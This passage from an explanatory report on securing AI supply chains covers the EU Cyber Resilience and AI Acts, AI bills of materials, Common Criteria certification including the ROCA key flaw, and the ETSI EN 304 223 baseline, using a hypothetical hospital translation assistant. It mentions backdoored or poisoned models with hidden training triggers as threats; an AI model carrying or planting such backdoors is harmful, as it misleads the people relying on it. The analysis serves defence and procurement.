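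The Act also exempts products covered by the EU's rules on medical devices. If the vendor's assistant legally counted as a medical device, the Act would not require an SBOM for it.

High-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act automatically satisfy that law's cyber-security requirement if they meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The manufacturer must still show separately that the system is accurate and robust. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally covers the requirements of both laws. However, to stop manufacturers from choosing the gentler law, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to cyber security when the product is on that act's list of important or critical products and the AI Act would have let the manufacturer assess itself.

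The manufacturer of such a system compiles a single technical file for both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the file to include the SBOM, a risk assessment and test reports, and Annex IV of the AI Act requires it to describe the training methods, the datasets and where the data came from. This may be the closest thing in any law to a compulsory AIBOM. It is seriously limited for a buyer, because the AI Act part can be ordinary prose, which software can't search for a particular dataset, and the file goes to officials and assessors instead of customers.

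The AI Act's high-risk rules may also take effect later than lawmakers first planned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until the end of 2027 to leave time for standards and guidelines, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The member states and the European Parliament had to approve the proposal. If they did, the high-risk rules would begin at about the same time as most of the Cyber Resilience Act.

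### Knowing the parts before agreeing on a form

Friedman and Leiserson want governments to require AIBOMs eventually, but they think it would be a mistake to do so before there is agreement on what they should contain. Vendors would have to produce a different version for each customer, and industry would fight the rule. Until then, they suggest that buyers and regulators impose a simpler duty on suppliers to know what is in their products, answer questions about it, and keep track of what they do not know.

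The payment card industry's security standard already requires companies that handle card data to keep an inventory of custom software and the outside components in it, though it leaves the details of the inventory to the company. Friedman and Leiserson's model contract clause extends the idea to every component of an AI system, including models, datasets, tools and outside services. The records must let the supplier work out promptly whether a newly discovered problem affects it. For the software, however, the clause requires a machine-readable SBOM, because that format is already mature.

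Friedman and Leiserson expect customers to make two kinds of request. The first follows news of a danger. If researchers announced a backdoor in medical-base 2, the hospital's vendor would have to establish whether its assistant was affected, how badly, and what to do. The second is about a particular kind of supplier or source. Friedman and Leiserson mention a law that requires US government contractors to certify that they do not use hardware from three named Chinese companies. A European buyer might likewise ask whether any of the training data was collected in a country without privacy laws, and accept a certificate or an outside assessment without seeing the data.

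Friedman and Leiserson concede that leaving the records with the supplier is a weakness. The customer depends on the supplier's attestation that the records exist and are good enough, which is also the main problem with the American form. They think laws against false claims, and contract law, can reduce the risk "if the requirements are clear enough", and that outside certifiers could help. But the requirements are deliberately loose so that suppliers can meet them in different ways, and Friedman and Leiserson admit that self-attestation to vague requirements may not give companies enough reason to collect the data at all.

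Their version still seems better than the form in one respect. It is almost impossible to disprove "We make a good-faith effort to secure our components", but a customer who learns that a specific claim such as "Nothing in this product derives from medical-base 2" was false has a much simpler case in court. A bill of materials simplifies the case further, they point out, because any difference between the bill and the product can itself be a breach of contract.

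The approach does little to speed up the response to a new flaw. With forty suppliers, the hospital would have to send forty questions on the day the flaw became public and then wait for answers, which is roughly what happened with Log4Shell. Friedman and Leiserson accept that buyers should eventually hold the information themselves, and regard the duty to answer questions as a step towards that. Their draft wording for legislators gives an official 540 days to settle the fields of an AIBOM, then gives agencies 180 days to start requiring it in contracts. A government that had adopted the plan when they published it in June 2026 would still rely on its suppliers' answers until about the middle of 2028.

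## Common Criteria: certificates that allied states accept from one another

A supplier's answers are of little use when the supplier cannot examine the part either. For example, the hospital's vendor signs its weights with a secret key, and anyone who copies that key can sign a replacement model in the vendor's name. A careful vendor keeps the key in a *hardware security module*, a tamper-resistant box that signs files without revealing the key. But neither the vendor nor the hospital can tell whether the box works as its maker promises.

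Governments have certified this kind of equipment for more than 25 years under the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. *Chain of trust*, a study from Masaryk University in Czechia (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024), reports that 5,394 products had passed by November 2023. More than thirty states accept at least some of one another's certificates, so the vendor can buy a module that a laboratory in another country has tested.

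### How a product earns a certificate

The process usually starts with a *protection profile*, a set of security requirements for one category of product. There are profiles for hardware security modules, smartcards, firewalls and many other products. A profile that covers the vendor's module might require it to erase its keys if somebody opens the case.

The maker then writes a *security target*, its claim about one product. It identifies the version, draws a boundary around the parts under evaluation, lists the threats and describes the functions that counter them. It also records assumptions, for instance that the module sits in a locked room. A maker can apply without a protection profile and define every requirement itself, which lets it choose easy ones.

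Next, the maker hires an accredited laboratory. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review by a former evaluator at a US laboratory, describes the work as mostly attempting things the product should block and checking that it does. Evaluators set up the device using the maker's manual, type wrong passwords and present broken security credentials. They also offer it one encryption method at a time, and may find that it supports only nine of the twelve listed in the security target. Finally, they search public sources for known flaws that might apply and try to exploit them.

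The laboratory sends its findings to a certification body, traditionally a government agency, which reviews them and issues the certificate. The security target and a summary report become public, but the laboratory's detailed report does not. An evaluation often takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, an arrangement that *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) calls a conflict of interest. The certification body's review is the main safeguard against a lenient laboratory, but the reviewers depend heavily on the evidence the laboratory recorded.

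The *evaluation assurance level* (EAL), from 1 to 7, traditionally sets the depth of an evaluation. Makers can add requirements from a higher level, shown by a plus sign, as in "EAL5+".

| Level | What the evaluators get beyond the level below | Attacker they normally assume |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product and its manuals | Basic |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design and the maker's own test results | Basic |
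| EAL3 | Evidence of controls where the maker develops the product | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | Slightly better than basic |
| EAL5 | A more rigorous, partly formal description of the design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Stronger evidence that the code follows the design | High |
| EAL7 | A mathematical specification of the design | High |

A basic attacker has little time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. Patel points out that products worth certifying tend to attract much more capable attackers. The United States has dropped the levels and now evaluates every product in a category against the same profile.

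### A named version, set up in one way

A certificate covers one version of a product, in one configuration, against the threats in its security target. If the module's maker releases version 4.2 after the laboratory tested 4.1, the certificate does not cover 4.2. The certificate also stops applying if the vendor's engineer switches on a backup feature that the evaluated configuration disables. Patel says makers often describe this configuration in a separate supplement, and administrators can run a certified product for years without learning that the supplement exists.

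Assumptions can exclude most of what a buyer cares about from the evaluation. The 2023 study describes a certified network camera whose report includes the assumption that attackers cannot connect a malicious device to its local network. The evaluators therefore probably never tested the camera against the most obvious attack. The security target is public, but a buyer has to read it to learn of such assumptions.

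Testing can also miss simple attacks within the evaluated boundary. Researchers defeated a certified PIN-entry device, the keypad on which shoppers type their card codes, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The evaluation missed this attack because evaluators look only for weaknesses they can think of.

There is some evidence that deeper evaluation helps. The Masaryk researchers matched 5,356 certificates with the US government's database of known flaws and found at least one flaw for 362 of them, about 7 per cent. Products evaluated at higher levels had less severe flaws on average (a correlation of −0.28, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but hardly fewer of them (−0.02). The researchers left smartcards out of this comparison because their makers seldom report flaws to the database, so it does not cover the most heavily evaluated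 products. It also does not include uncertified products.

### Which states accept which certificates

Some members of the *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement* (CCRA) both issue certificates and accept those of other members. They include the United States, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Turkey. Other members, such as Austria, the Czech Republic and, since August 2025, Cyprus, only accept certificates. The members recognise certificates up to a limit that they lowered in 2014.

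Before 2014, members of the arrangement recognised one another's evaluations up to EAL4. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products* page, they now recognise only EAL1 and EAL2, plus a commitment by the maker to repair flaws. They treat a higher certificate as EAL2 unless the product follows a *collaborative protection profile*, which is written by an international group of experts, endorsed by the members and can go up to EAL4. Without such a profile, a German EAL5 certificate is recognised in Japan only as EAL2 under the arrangement.

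The members narrowed recognition because they wanted results that laboratories in different countries could reproduce at reasonable cost. Two firewalls could each reach EAL4 after quite different tests, because each maker had written its own security target. A collaborative profile prescribes the tests as well as the requirements, which makes a foreign certificate easier to trust. But experts must first agree on a profile for each product category, and many categories still have none.

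The states also check one another. According to CSEC's *302 CCRA-certificate approval* (2025), a procedure from the Swedish certification authority, a state that wants to start issuing certificates must let other members observe certifications in progress. Existing issuers undergo periodic assessments, which may include a review of at least one certificate, interviews and a visit for each private certification body under the state's supervision. Such an assessment could reveal an incompetent body but would easily miss one bad evaluation among fifty good ones.

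### Europe's own scheme

The EU has since built its own version, the European Common Criteria-based scheme (EUCC). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the scheme, which started operating in early 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act relies on European certification schemes of this kind for the most sensitive products. Under the EUCC, a maker cannot assess its own product. Certificates come at two levels, "substantial" for resistance to basic attackers and "high" for anything stronger, and normally last at most five years. The maker must also promise that every product it sells as certified is "strictly identical" to the one that passed.

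The EUCC replaced the separate national schemes, which could issue no new certificates after 27 February 2026. In Sweden, private certification bodies are taking over the work. This created a problem with the CCRA, whose members require governments to issue certificates or supervise whoever does. The members agreed that a private body may put the CCRA mark on an EUCC certificate if a government authority has licensed the body and checks each certificate. If the authority finds a problem, it refuses the mark, "with no effect on the EUCC certificate". A module could therefore hold a certificate valid throughout the EU that Japan and the United States had no duty to recognise.

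The start has not been entirely smooth. European Accreditation held its *Workshop on Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2026) that April for the national bodies that accredit laboratories. The notice mentions several issues that had come up over two years and needed a common approach.

The EUCC was also slow to arrive. It was the first scheme produced under the 2019 law that allowed European schemes, and it took nearly five years even though the Common Criteria already existed. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a revised law under which a new scheme would normally be ready within 12 months. A faster procedure would help anyone who wants a European scheme for AI, but it would not shorten the evaluation of a particular product. It would also leave less time to work out what evaluators should test, and nobody has settled that for trained models.

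### How one certificate supports another

Many certified products contain other certified products. An identity card might consist of a chip from one company, an operating system from another and a signing application from a third. In a *composite evaluation*, a laboratory evaluates the chip first. The evaluators of the next layer then check that the operating system follows the chip maker's instructions, without testing the chip again. This saves a lot of money, but a mistake in the chip's evaluation carries over to every layer above it.

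The 2024 study mapped these dependencies by searching the public documents of all 5,394 products for references to other certificates, and found 2,712. Two researchers labelled 400 of these references by hand, as either reuse of a component or a link to an earlier version, and trained software to classify the rest. The software is right about nine times in ten, so the totals below are approximate.

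| Type of product | Share that reuses a certified component |
|---|---|
| Smartcards and their chips | 62% |
| Related devices, such as those for digital signatures | 12% |
| Everything else | 3% |

The average smartcard relied on nearly two other certified products. The ten components with the widest reach, all microcontrollers or other chips, together supported 196 other products and 23 per cent of the smartcards with valid certificates in November 2023. The researchers conclude that more than 10 per cent of all certified products depend on about a dozen components. Their detailed figures support this for smartcards but not for the whole collection, since 196 is under 4 per cent of 5,394.

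A flaw in a component does not always spread to a product that references it, because the product may not use the faulty function. The researchers therefore read 245 references to the most widely used component in each of several groups, and found that 69 per cent described a product containing the whole component.

Old certificates are a further risk, because attacks improve. The German and Dutch authorities require the oldest certificate in a composite product to be re-evaluated every 18 months. Only 1 per cent of Dutch smartcard certificates appeared to break this rule, against 23 per cent of German ones. Some of these apparent breaches may be false alarms, since authorities don't publish every reassessment, but false alarms seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

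### ROCA: a flaw under the certified chips

In the study, 77 other certified products relied on a chip from the German company Infineon, more than on any other component. The chip contained a software library with a serious flaw, called ROCA, which researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues made public in October 2017.

The library generated keys for RSA, a common method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains a large number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Anyone who works out p and q from N has the secret key. Finding large primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon used a shortcut. It built each prime in this form:

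p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is a fixed number, the product of many small primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), while k and a are random. "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so the chip wasted less time on candidates that turned out not to be prime.

The shortcut left a pattern in the primes. If M were only 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, ordinary primes above 7 could leave 48 different remainders when divided by M, but powers of 65537 would leave only 12. The real M is the product of dozens of small primes or more, depending on the length of the key, so the permitted remainders are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Since p and q both follow the pattern, so does N. Anyone could therefore recognise a flawed key from its public half, and an attacker could use the pattern to find p far faster than if it were a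 properly random prime.

*ROCA*, the page CRoCS published on the cryptographic library flaw it discovered, explains that the flaw made it practical to break keys of common lengths, including 2,048 bits, without touching the card. The library had been in products certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) estimates that a billion or more chips were affected worldwide, in passports, driving licences and access cards. About 800,000 were in Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign documents and to vote online. An attacker could in theory have signed as the holder of any of those cards.

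The affected certified products are harder to count. The 2023 study linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that cited those 16, though some products covered by the 119 may never have used the faulty function.

The evaluations missed the flaw for several reasons. Every key the chip made worked correctly, so a test of signing or encryption would have passed. The random numbers used in the formula were sound, so testing the random number generator would not have helped either. The search for known flaws found nothing because nobody had published this one. Patel adds that no step in the method can tell an evaluator how to find an unknown flaw, so the outcome depends on skill, curiosity and the time left. Evaluators at this level normally see detailed designs, so a cryptographer who studied the formula might well have noticed the missing randomness. We don't know whether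 one did, because the laboratories' reports are confidential. A specialist's review could also have caught Log4Shell, but in that case nobody was paying for one.

The certificates could still have helped to find the affected products. But a warning that an Austrian organisation sent to EU governments in June 2017 named two card products and their integrator, but not the chip's manufacturer. Estonia did not realise that its cards were affected until September, shortly before local elections. The 2023 study reconstructs the search. Starting from the two products, the researchers could trace the chips inside them and then more than a hundred other certificates. They had to search for the library itself to find the Estonian certificate, because Estonia's cards used a different Infineon chip with the same library. A bill of materials for each card, with the library's name and version, would have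 made this search quick.

### Which parts under an AI system have certificates

An AI system can already use certified hardware. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) recommends protection profiles for several components that the training and signing schemes described earlier depend on. A profile for a type of product does not mean that every product of that type is certified, so a buyer still has to look up the exact model.

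| Part | Is there a profile or certificate? | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware security module that holds the signing key | Profiles exist | Whether the files that the vendor signs are safe |
| TPM, the chip that records which software a machine loaded | A profile exists | Whether that software is any good |
| Trusted execution environment, the protected area in a processor | A profile exists, first certified in 2014 | Whether the data and code inside it are sound |
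| AI framework | One certificate, for Huawei's MindSpore 1.2 | Whether a model trained with it is secure |
| Trained model | Apparently neither | |

The Common Criteria has been used to certify MindSpore, Huawei's free toolkit for building and running AI models. The MindSpore website announced the certificate as the first for any AI framework. TÜV Rheinland Nederland (2022) issued it under the Dutch scheme, at EAL2+, after an evaluation by a laboratory in Delft. China is not a CCRA member, but a Chinese company can apply to a member state, and a certificate at this level falls within the limit for recognition abroad.

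The evaluation covered two uses, which sec-certs, the Masaryk group's public database, lists as "model hardening" and "attack". They appear to involve producing altered inputs that fool a model, then using them to make the model more resistant. Training a model with MindSpore and running a trained one, which are more ordinary uses, were out of scope. If the hospital's vendor had fine-tuned its translation model on MindSpore 1.2, the certificate would have been genuine but would not have covered any of the vendor's work. The certificate also applies "only to the specific version and release of the product in its evaluated configuration". It is valid until April 2027, although Huawei moved on to version 2 some years ago.

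No profile seems to cover a trained model, although proposals have begun to appear. *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (ICCC, 2026), presented at the annual Common Criteria conference in October 2026, proposes a modular profile for machine-learning systems in general. Evaluators would use conventional penetration testing on things that only AI systems have, rather than concentrate on attacking the model, as most work on AI security does. This seems a sensible use of the laboratories' skills. It should be suitable for testing whether an outsider can replace the weights, for example, but it looks less suited to finding a backdoor planted during training, since the system would be working exactly as it was trained.

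It is also difficult to write a testable security target for the translation assistant. The maker of the hardware security module can claim that "the key never leaves the box", and an evaluator can try to get it out. The hospital wants a claim like "the model never drops the word 'not'", but an evaluator could try ten thousand sentences and still miss a hidden trigger. A laboratory could test a narrower claim, such as an error rate on a stated set of sentences, but a certificate for that would give little assurance about other sentences.

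### Certifying something that keeps changing

Suppose someone did write a profile for models, and a vendor's May release passed. If the vendor fine-tuned the model again in June, it would have to stop calling the product certified or ask for the certificate to be extended to the changed model.

The Common Criteria has long allowed for updates, and a certificate can remain valid after the product changes. Under the EU's version of the process, the maker describes the change to the certification body, which judges whether it is minor or major. If the change does not harm the assurance that the certificate expresses, it is minor, and the body adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate, which continues. If the change might harm that assurance, it is major, and the laboratory has to evaluate the product again.

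This works well for a new logo on a screen or a corrected manual, but badly for repairs, because the European Commission gives fixing an exploitable flaw as an example of a *major* change. The reasoning is sound, since a hurried fix can break something else. However, an owner may have to choose between the certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that has no certificate yet. Patel describes whole fleets of certified products in this position, with some owners keeping the certified version and others installing the repaired one.

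Fine-tuning would probably count as a major change as well. The maker of ordinary software can often show that a change to one function doesn't affect the others, but nobody can currently do that reliably for a model. Training a model on new drug names, for example, may also alter how it handles negation. If a new evaluation took six months and the vendor released a model every three, the certificate for the March release would arrive in September, when even the June release was out of date. The vendor might reuse some earlier results, but if a full evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, paying even a quarter of that four times a year is a lot for a translation assistant.

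Makers under that pressure may look for ways to keep a change minor, as some makers of ordinary products appear to have done. The 2023 study found and examined 25 maintenance updates for products in which a flaw had come to light after certification. In one case the maker left the vulnerable feature in place and changed the manual so that the feature would stay switched off. Another update fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was certified three years earlier. In several cases the maker argued that a flaw lay outside the evaluated boundary, and gave its reasons in a document that outsiders cannot see.

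In composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates a component once and the evaluators of each product built on it reuse the result, which spreads the cost. This works for smartcards because the chip stays the same inside the finished card. Evaluators of a product built by fine-tuning medical-base 2 could not reuse a result in this way, because fine-tuning changes the model that the first laboratory tested. Composite evaluation would still suit a vendor that used medical-base 2 unchanged and put its own software around it.

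A vendor could also ask for a certificate that leaves the model out. The evaluation would cover the software that checks the signature on the weights, controls who can replace them and encrypts patients' speech, and would treat the weights as data that this software protects. The certificate could remain valid through every monthly release because the evaluated software would not change. The EUCC already requires certification reports to record any procedure the maker has for issuing patches and the results of its assessment, so evaluators could also examine how the vendor updates that software. The hospital would know that only the vendor can change the model, but would still have to check for itself whether the June release gets the doses right.

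## A shared baseline becomes a standard: from the 2023 joint guidelines to ETSI EN 304 223

A certificate for the software around the model would not help the hospital judge how its vendor picked medical-base 2, how it checked the conversations it bought, or how it tests each monthly release. Buyers and governments usually set expectations for these working practices through a security baseline. The best-known baseline for AI started in November 2023 as advice from British and American agencies. By December 2025 it had become a European Standard with 72 numbered provisions, though there is still no agreed way to check whether a company follows them.

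### Advice that eighteen countries endorsed

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA released *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 27 November 2023. They worked with 21 other agencies and ministries, and companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The guidelines are for providers of AI systems, including those who build on somebody else's model, as the hospital's vendor did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023) summarises the recommendations for four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance.

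Published counts of the endorsing countries disagree. Davis Wright Tremaine counts 17 besides the UK and the US, but ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence* lists only 16, including Chile, Israel, Nigeria and South Korea. Adding the UK and the US to those 16 makes 18, which matches the 23 agencies from 18 countries in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). It also fits the NCSC's announcement that agencies from 17 "other countries" had signed, since the US would be one of the 17. Eighteen is a large number of countries to endorse a security document, but the guidelines were advisory, so providers could ignore them without consequence.

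### From a British code to a European vote

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) rewrote the advice as a list of duties. It consulted the public from May to August 2024, and 80 per cent of respondents supported the plan. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) came out on 31 January. It adds a fifth phase, for the end of a system's life, and states which kind of organisation is mainly responsible for what.

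The code also separates what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do. DSIT defines "shall" as marking "a requirement for the voluntary Code". In practice, a company can ignore the code, but it cannot honestly claim to follow it while skipping a "shall". A "should" is only a recommendation.

DSIT had always intended to hand the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which has members well beyond Europe, including the Australian Signals Directorate. In April 2025 ETSI published the code as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then put the specification through its procedure for European Standards, in which national standards bodies consult people in their own countries and vote. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted EN 304 223. The British Standards Institution voted for Britain, and Hall's *Working towards a European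 baseline for secure AI* describes an online consultation session that November.

The vote mainly changed the text's status. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standards bodies of more than 30 European countries gathered comments on it. They then had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Serbia, which is not in the EU, published it in March as ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). A vendor selling in thirty countries therefore shouldn't face competing baselines from their standards bodies, which a British code could not have achieved.

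ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) hardly changes the wording of the British code, and its provisions on assets, supply chains and documentation are almost word for word the same. The definition of "end-users" still refers to "the voluntary Code", which no longer makes sense in a European Standard. "Affected entities" are defined as people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems", which, read literally, excludes a patient harmed by a wrong translation. This looks like a slip in the British text that nobody corrected in committee or during the three months of consultation and voting. It matters little because few duties depend on the definition, but it suggests that reviewers did not check the text line by line.

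### Thirteen principles in five phases

EN 304 223 covers AI systems intended for deployment and excludes those that academics build purely for research. The table shows the number of provisions in the standard. Some "shall" provisions also contain a "should", and the last column includes only provisions with no "shall".

| Phase | Principle, in brief | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
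| Design | 1. Teach staff about threats to AI | 4 | 1 |
| | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 8 | 1 |
| | 3. Assess threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| | 4. Keep people responsible for the system | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
| | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
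| | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support end-users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and fixes | 2 | 2 |
| | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 49 | 23 |

The standard is stricter about how an organisation manages its own affairs than about measures that are expensive or hard to carry out with AI. For example, anyone claiming conformity must keep logs, but the standard only recommends analysing them for odd behaviour and using independent security testers.

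ETSI assigns duties by role, and one organisation can have several roles. A *developer* creates or adapts a model or system, so the hospital's vendor and the developer of medical-base 2 both count. A *system operator* deploys a system within its own infrastructure or maintains it, so the hospital is one. A *data custodian* controls data permissions and integrity, so the company that sold the medical conversations is probably one. The nurses are *end-users*.

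File-sharing platforms don't fit any of these roles well. DSIT wrote in the British code that organisations that sell or offer models but don't develop or deploy them were unlikely to be in scope. The platform from which the vendor downloaded medical-base 2 could therefore host a look-alike model without breaching any of the 72 provisions.

### Assets, supply chain and documents at the hospital

Principles 5, 7 and 8 matter most for components. The table applies their main provisions to the translation assistant.

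| What to do | Who | Force | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an inventory of assets and how they connect | Developers, operators, data custodians | Shall | The hospital, the vendor and the data company each keep their own |
| Plan recovery from attacks on AI | Operators | Shall | The hospital plans for someone swapping the model |
| Make sure it can restore a known good state | Operators | Should | The hospital keeps the last release it approved |
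| Justify in writing any poorly documented component | Operators | Shall | The hospital explains why it accepts medical-base 2 |
| Share that justification with end-users | Operators | Shall | The nurses can read it |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before use | Developers, operators | Shall | The vendor retests medical-base 2 and the hospital retests the assistant |
| Tell end-users before updating a model | Operators | Shall | The nurses hear about the June release in advance |
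| Publish hashes of model components that others receive | Developers | Shall | The hospital can check the weights |
| Record where public training data came from | Developers | Shall | The developer of medical-base 2 keeps a record |
| Include the web address and date in that record | Developers | Should | The record might say only "web pages" |
| Give design documents to operators | Developers | Should | The vendor may keep them to itself |
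| Log changes to system prompts | Developers | Should | Nobody may know who changed the assistant's standing instructions |

The biggest weakness for a buyer is that the vendor can keep a record without sharing it. The vendor could meet every "shall" in principle 8 while giving the hospital only hashes. The record would still have some use, because the vendor could search it when researchers report a poisoned public dataset, which is ETSI's stated reason for recording web addresses and dates. But the hospital would have to wait for the vendor's answer, as it would under Friedman and Leiserson's duty to know.

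The fine-tuning data has even less protection. The compulsory record covers only data from publicly available sources, and the vendor bought its conversations privately. A weaker provision applies to them, under which documents "should" include the sources of training data, including fine-tuning data. The data company has to keep an inventory and protect sensitive data, but principle 8, on documentation, applies primarily to developers. So nobody has a firm duty to find out which clinics the conversations came from.

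It's also unclear who has to justify using medical-base 2. ETSI places that duty on system operators who "use or adapt" poorly documented models. The vendor is a developer because it chose and adapted the model, but it is also an operator only if it deploys or maintains the assistant for the hospital under contract. If it only sells the software, the hospital has to justify a model it did not choose and may not know it has, and will probably copy the justification from the vendor's marketing material.

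The standard handles the dosage problem better than principle 8 alone suggests. Under principle 8, developers only "should" document known limitations, but principle 10 requires operators to give end-users guidance that highlights limitations and ways the system might fail. It also requires an outside developer to supply the information operators need for that guidance. If the vendor knows that the assistant confuses dosage units in one language, it has to tell the hospital, and the hospital has to tell the nurses.

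Principle 10 also requires the hospital to tell end-users where their data goes, which should make them aware of the outside speech service. The vendor must assess that service's security before relying on it, but ensuring that the provider itself follows EN 304 223 is only a recommendation.

A smaller problem is that ETSI's provision requires hashes so that others can verify a component's "authenticity", but does not require a signature, which is needed to tie a file to its maker.

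ETSI also does not prescribe a format for the inventory or require anyone to hand it over. It only lists CISA's page on SBOMs as background reading for the supply-chain principle. Companies that want a detailed list of fields have to use something like the G7's. ETSI went further in TS 104 033, a specification for AI data centres. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that the platform itself would support a "Model Bill of Materials" with verifiable records of how a model was developed and trained. A vendor that trained its model on such a platform might get much of its documentation as a by-product.

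### No agreed test yet

The standard refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating AI systems against its provisions. According to a January 2026 notice carried by Wired-Gov, a British public-sector news service, that document was still in development. It does not seem to have been published since, and there seems to be no scheme that certifies against EN 304 223, so a vendor's claim of conformity is a self-attestation.

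ETSI has produced a test document before, for internet-connected household devices. Its baseline for those devices, EN 303 645, targets elementary weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. The test document, TS 103 701, gives manufacturers and others a method for assessing a device against the baseline. The German BSI values the method because it makes results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*.

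The same approach should work for part of the AI standard. An assessor can easily see whether a developer has published hashes and a policy for receiving reports of flaws. Checking an inventory takes more effort, because the assessor would have to examine the system to notice that the inventory omits a library. Under another provision, developers and operators "shall ensure" that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. Nobody knows how to build a language model that withstands every hostile input, so an assessor who applied this literally would fail every chatbot on the market. ETSI partly acknowledges this under the next principle, where it warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

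Hall, who works at DSIT, describes the requirements as "clear, testable". That is true of the hash requirement, but not of "proportionate protections", the standard's only instruction on confidential weights. Much of what the baseline requires in practice will depend on what TS 104 216 accepts as evidence. Until that is settled, two vendors could claim conformity after doing quite different amounts of work.

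### What the standard counts for in EU law

European Standards are not laws, but some have legal effect. Under many EU product laws, authorities presume that a product meets the legal requirements if it follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the European Commission has requested and accepted for that law. EN 304 223 does not appear to be harmonised. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under the directives or regulations that the standard supports.

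Two other European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that support the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists their drafts, which include a separate standard on cyber security for AI systems, prEN 18282. If the assistant counted as a high-risk system, the vendor would probably want to follow that standard once it is finished. ETSI has published a comparison of EN 304 223 with the AI Act and presents the standard as "positioned to support" the Act's cyber security rules. The comparison may save the vendor some work, but it gives no presumption of compliance.

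The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also separate. ETSI put 17 of them forward for approval in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The first European standard supporting the Act was published on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). A vendor that has worked to meet EN 304 223 would have done some of the same work, including on handling flaws, but would still have to show separately that it meets the Act.

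The standard can still bind a vendor through a contract. If the hospital writes EN 304 223 into its purchase terms and the vendor agrees, failing to meet a "shall" provision becomes a breach of contract. The hospital could also make selected recommendations mandatory. The most useful would be those on handing over documents and on treating a major update as a new version and testing it again, because the vendor releases a new model every month.

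### Ten questions for a vendor

The supply-chain guidance that NCSC-NZ and seven other agencies published in March 2026 is easier for a buyer to use than the standard. It assigns no roles and contains no "shall". For each of the five types of component, it describes the main risks and attaches a "key question" to every risk. The table rewords the ten questions as the hospital might put them to its vendor.

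| Component | Question | Some of the measures the agencies suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Where does your training data come from, and how do you know it is sound? | A documented method of collection |
| Data | How do you know that nobody has tampered with it? | Quarantine; training several models on different data and comparing them |
| Data | How do you limit the damage if someone extracts it from the model? | Removing personal details before training |
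| Model | How do you check that a saved model file is safe? | File formats that cannot carry executable code |
| Model | How do you know that nobody has altered the model's behaviour? | Performance tests, then monitoring |
| Model | How do you know that it hides no malware? | Scanners; removing or retraining some of the weights |
| Model | How does it cope with inputs designed to fool it? | Training it on hostile examples |
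| Software | How do you keep flaws in libraries out of the product? | An SBOM, scanning and security fixes |
| Hardware | How do you reduce openings for attack in the machines? | Signed drivers; a separate network for administrators |
| Services | How do you guard against an outside provider's poor security? | Audit rights and shared duties in the contract |

Most of these questions begin with "how", so the vendor has to describe something instead of just answering yes. That makes them harder to evade than the American attestation form, on which an executive could sign for "a good-faith effort". But the replies are difficult to judge. The vendor might say that it compares the conversations' hash with the one from the data company. That answer is true and sensible, but the check would not catch rows that the data company itself had planted, and a busy purchasing officer might tick the box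 anyway.

### How the guidance changed in five months

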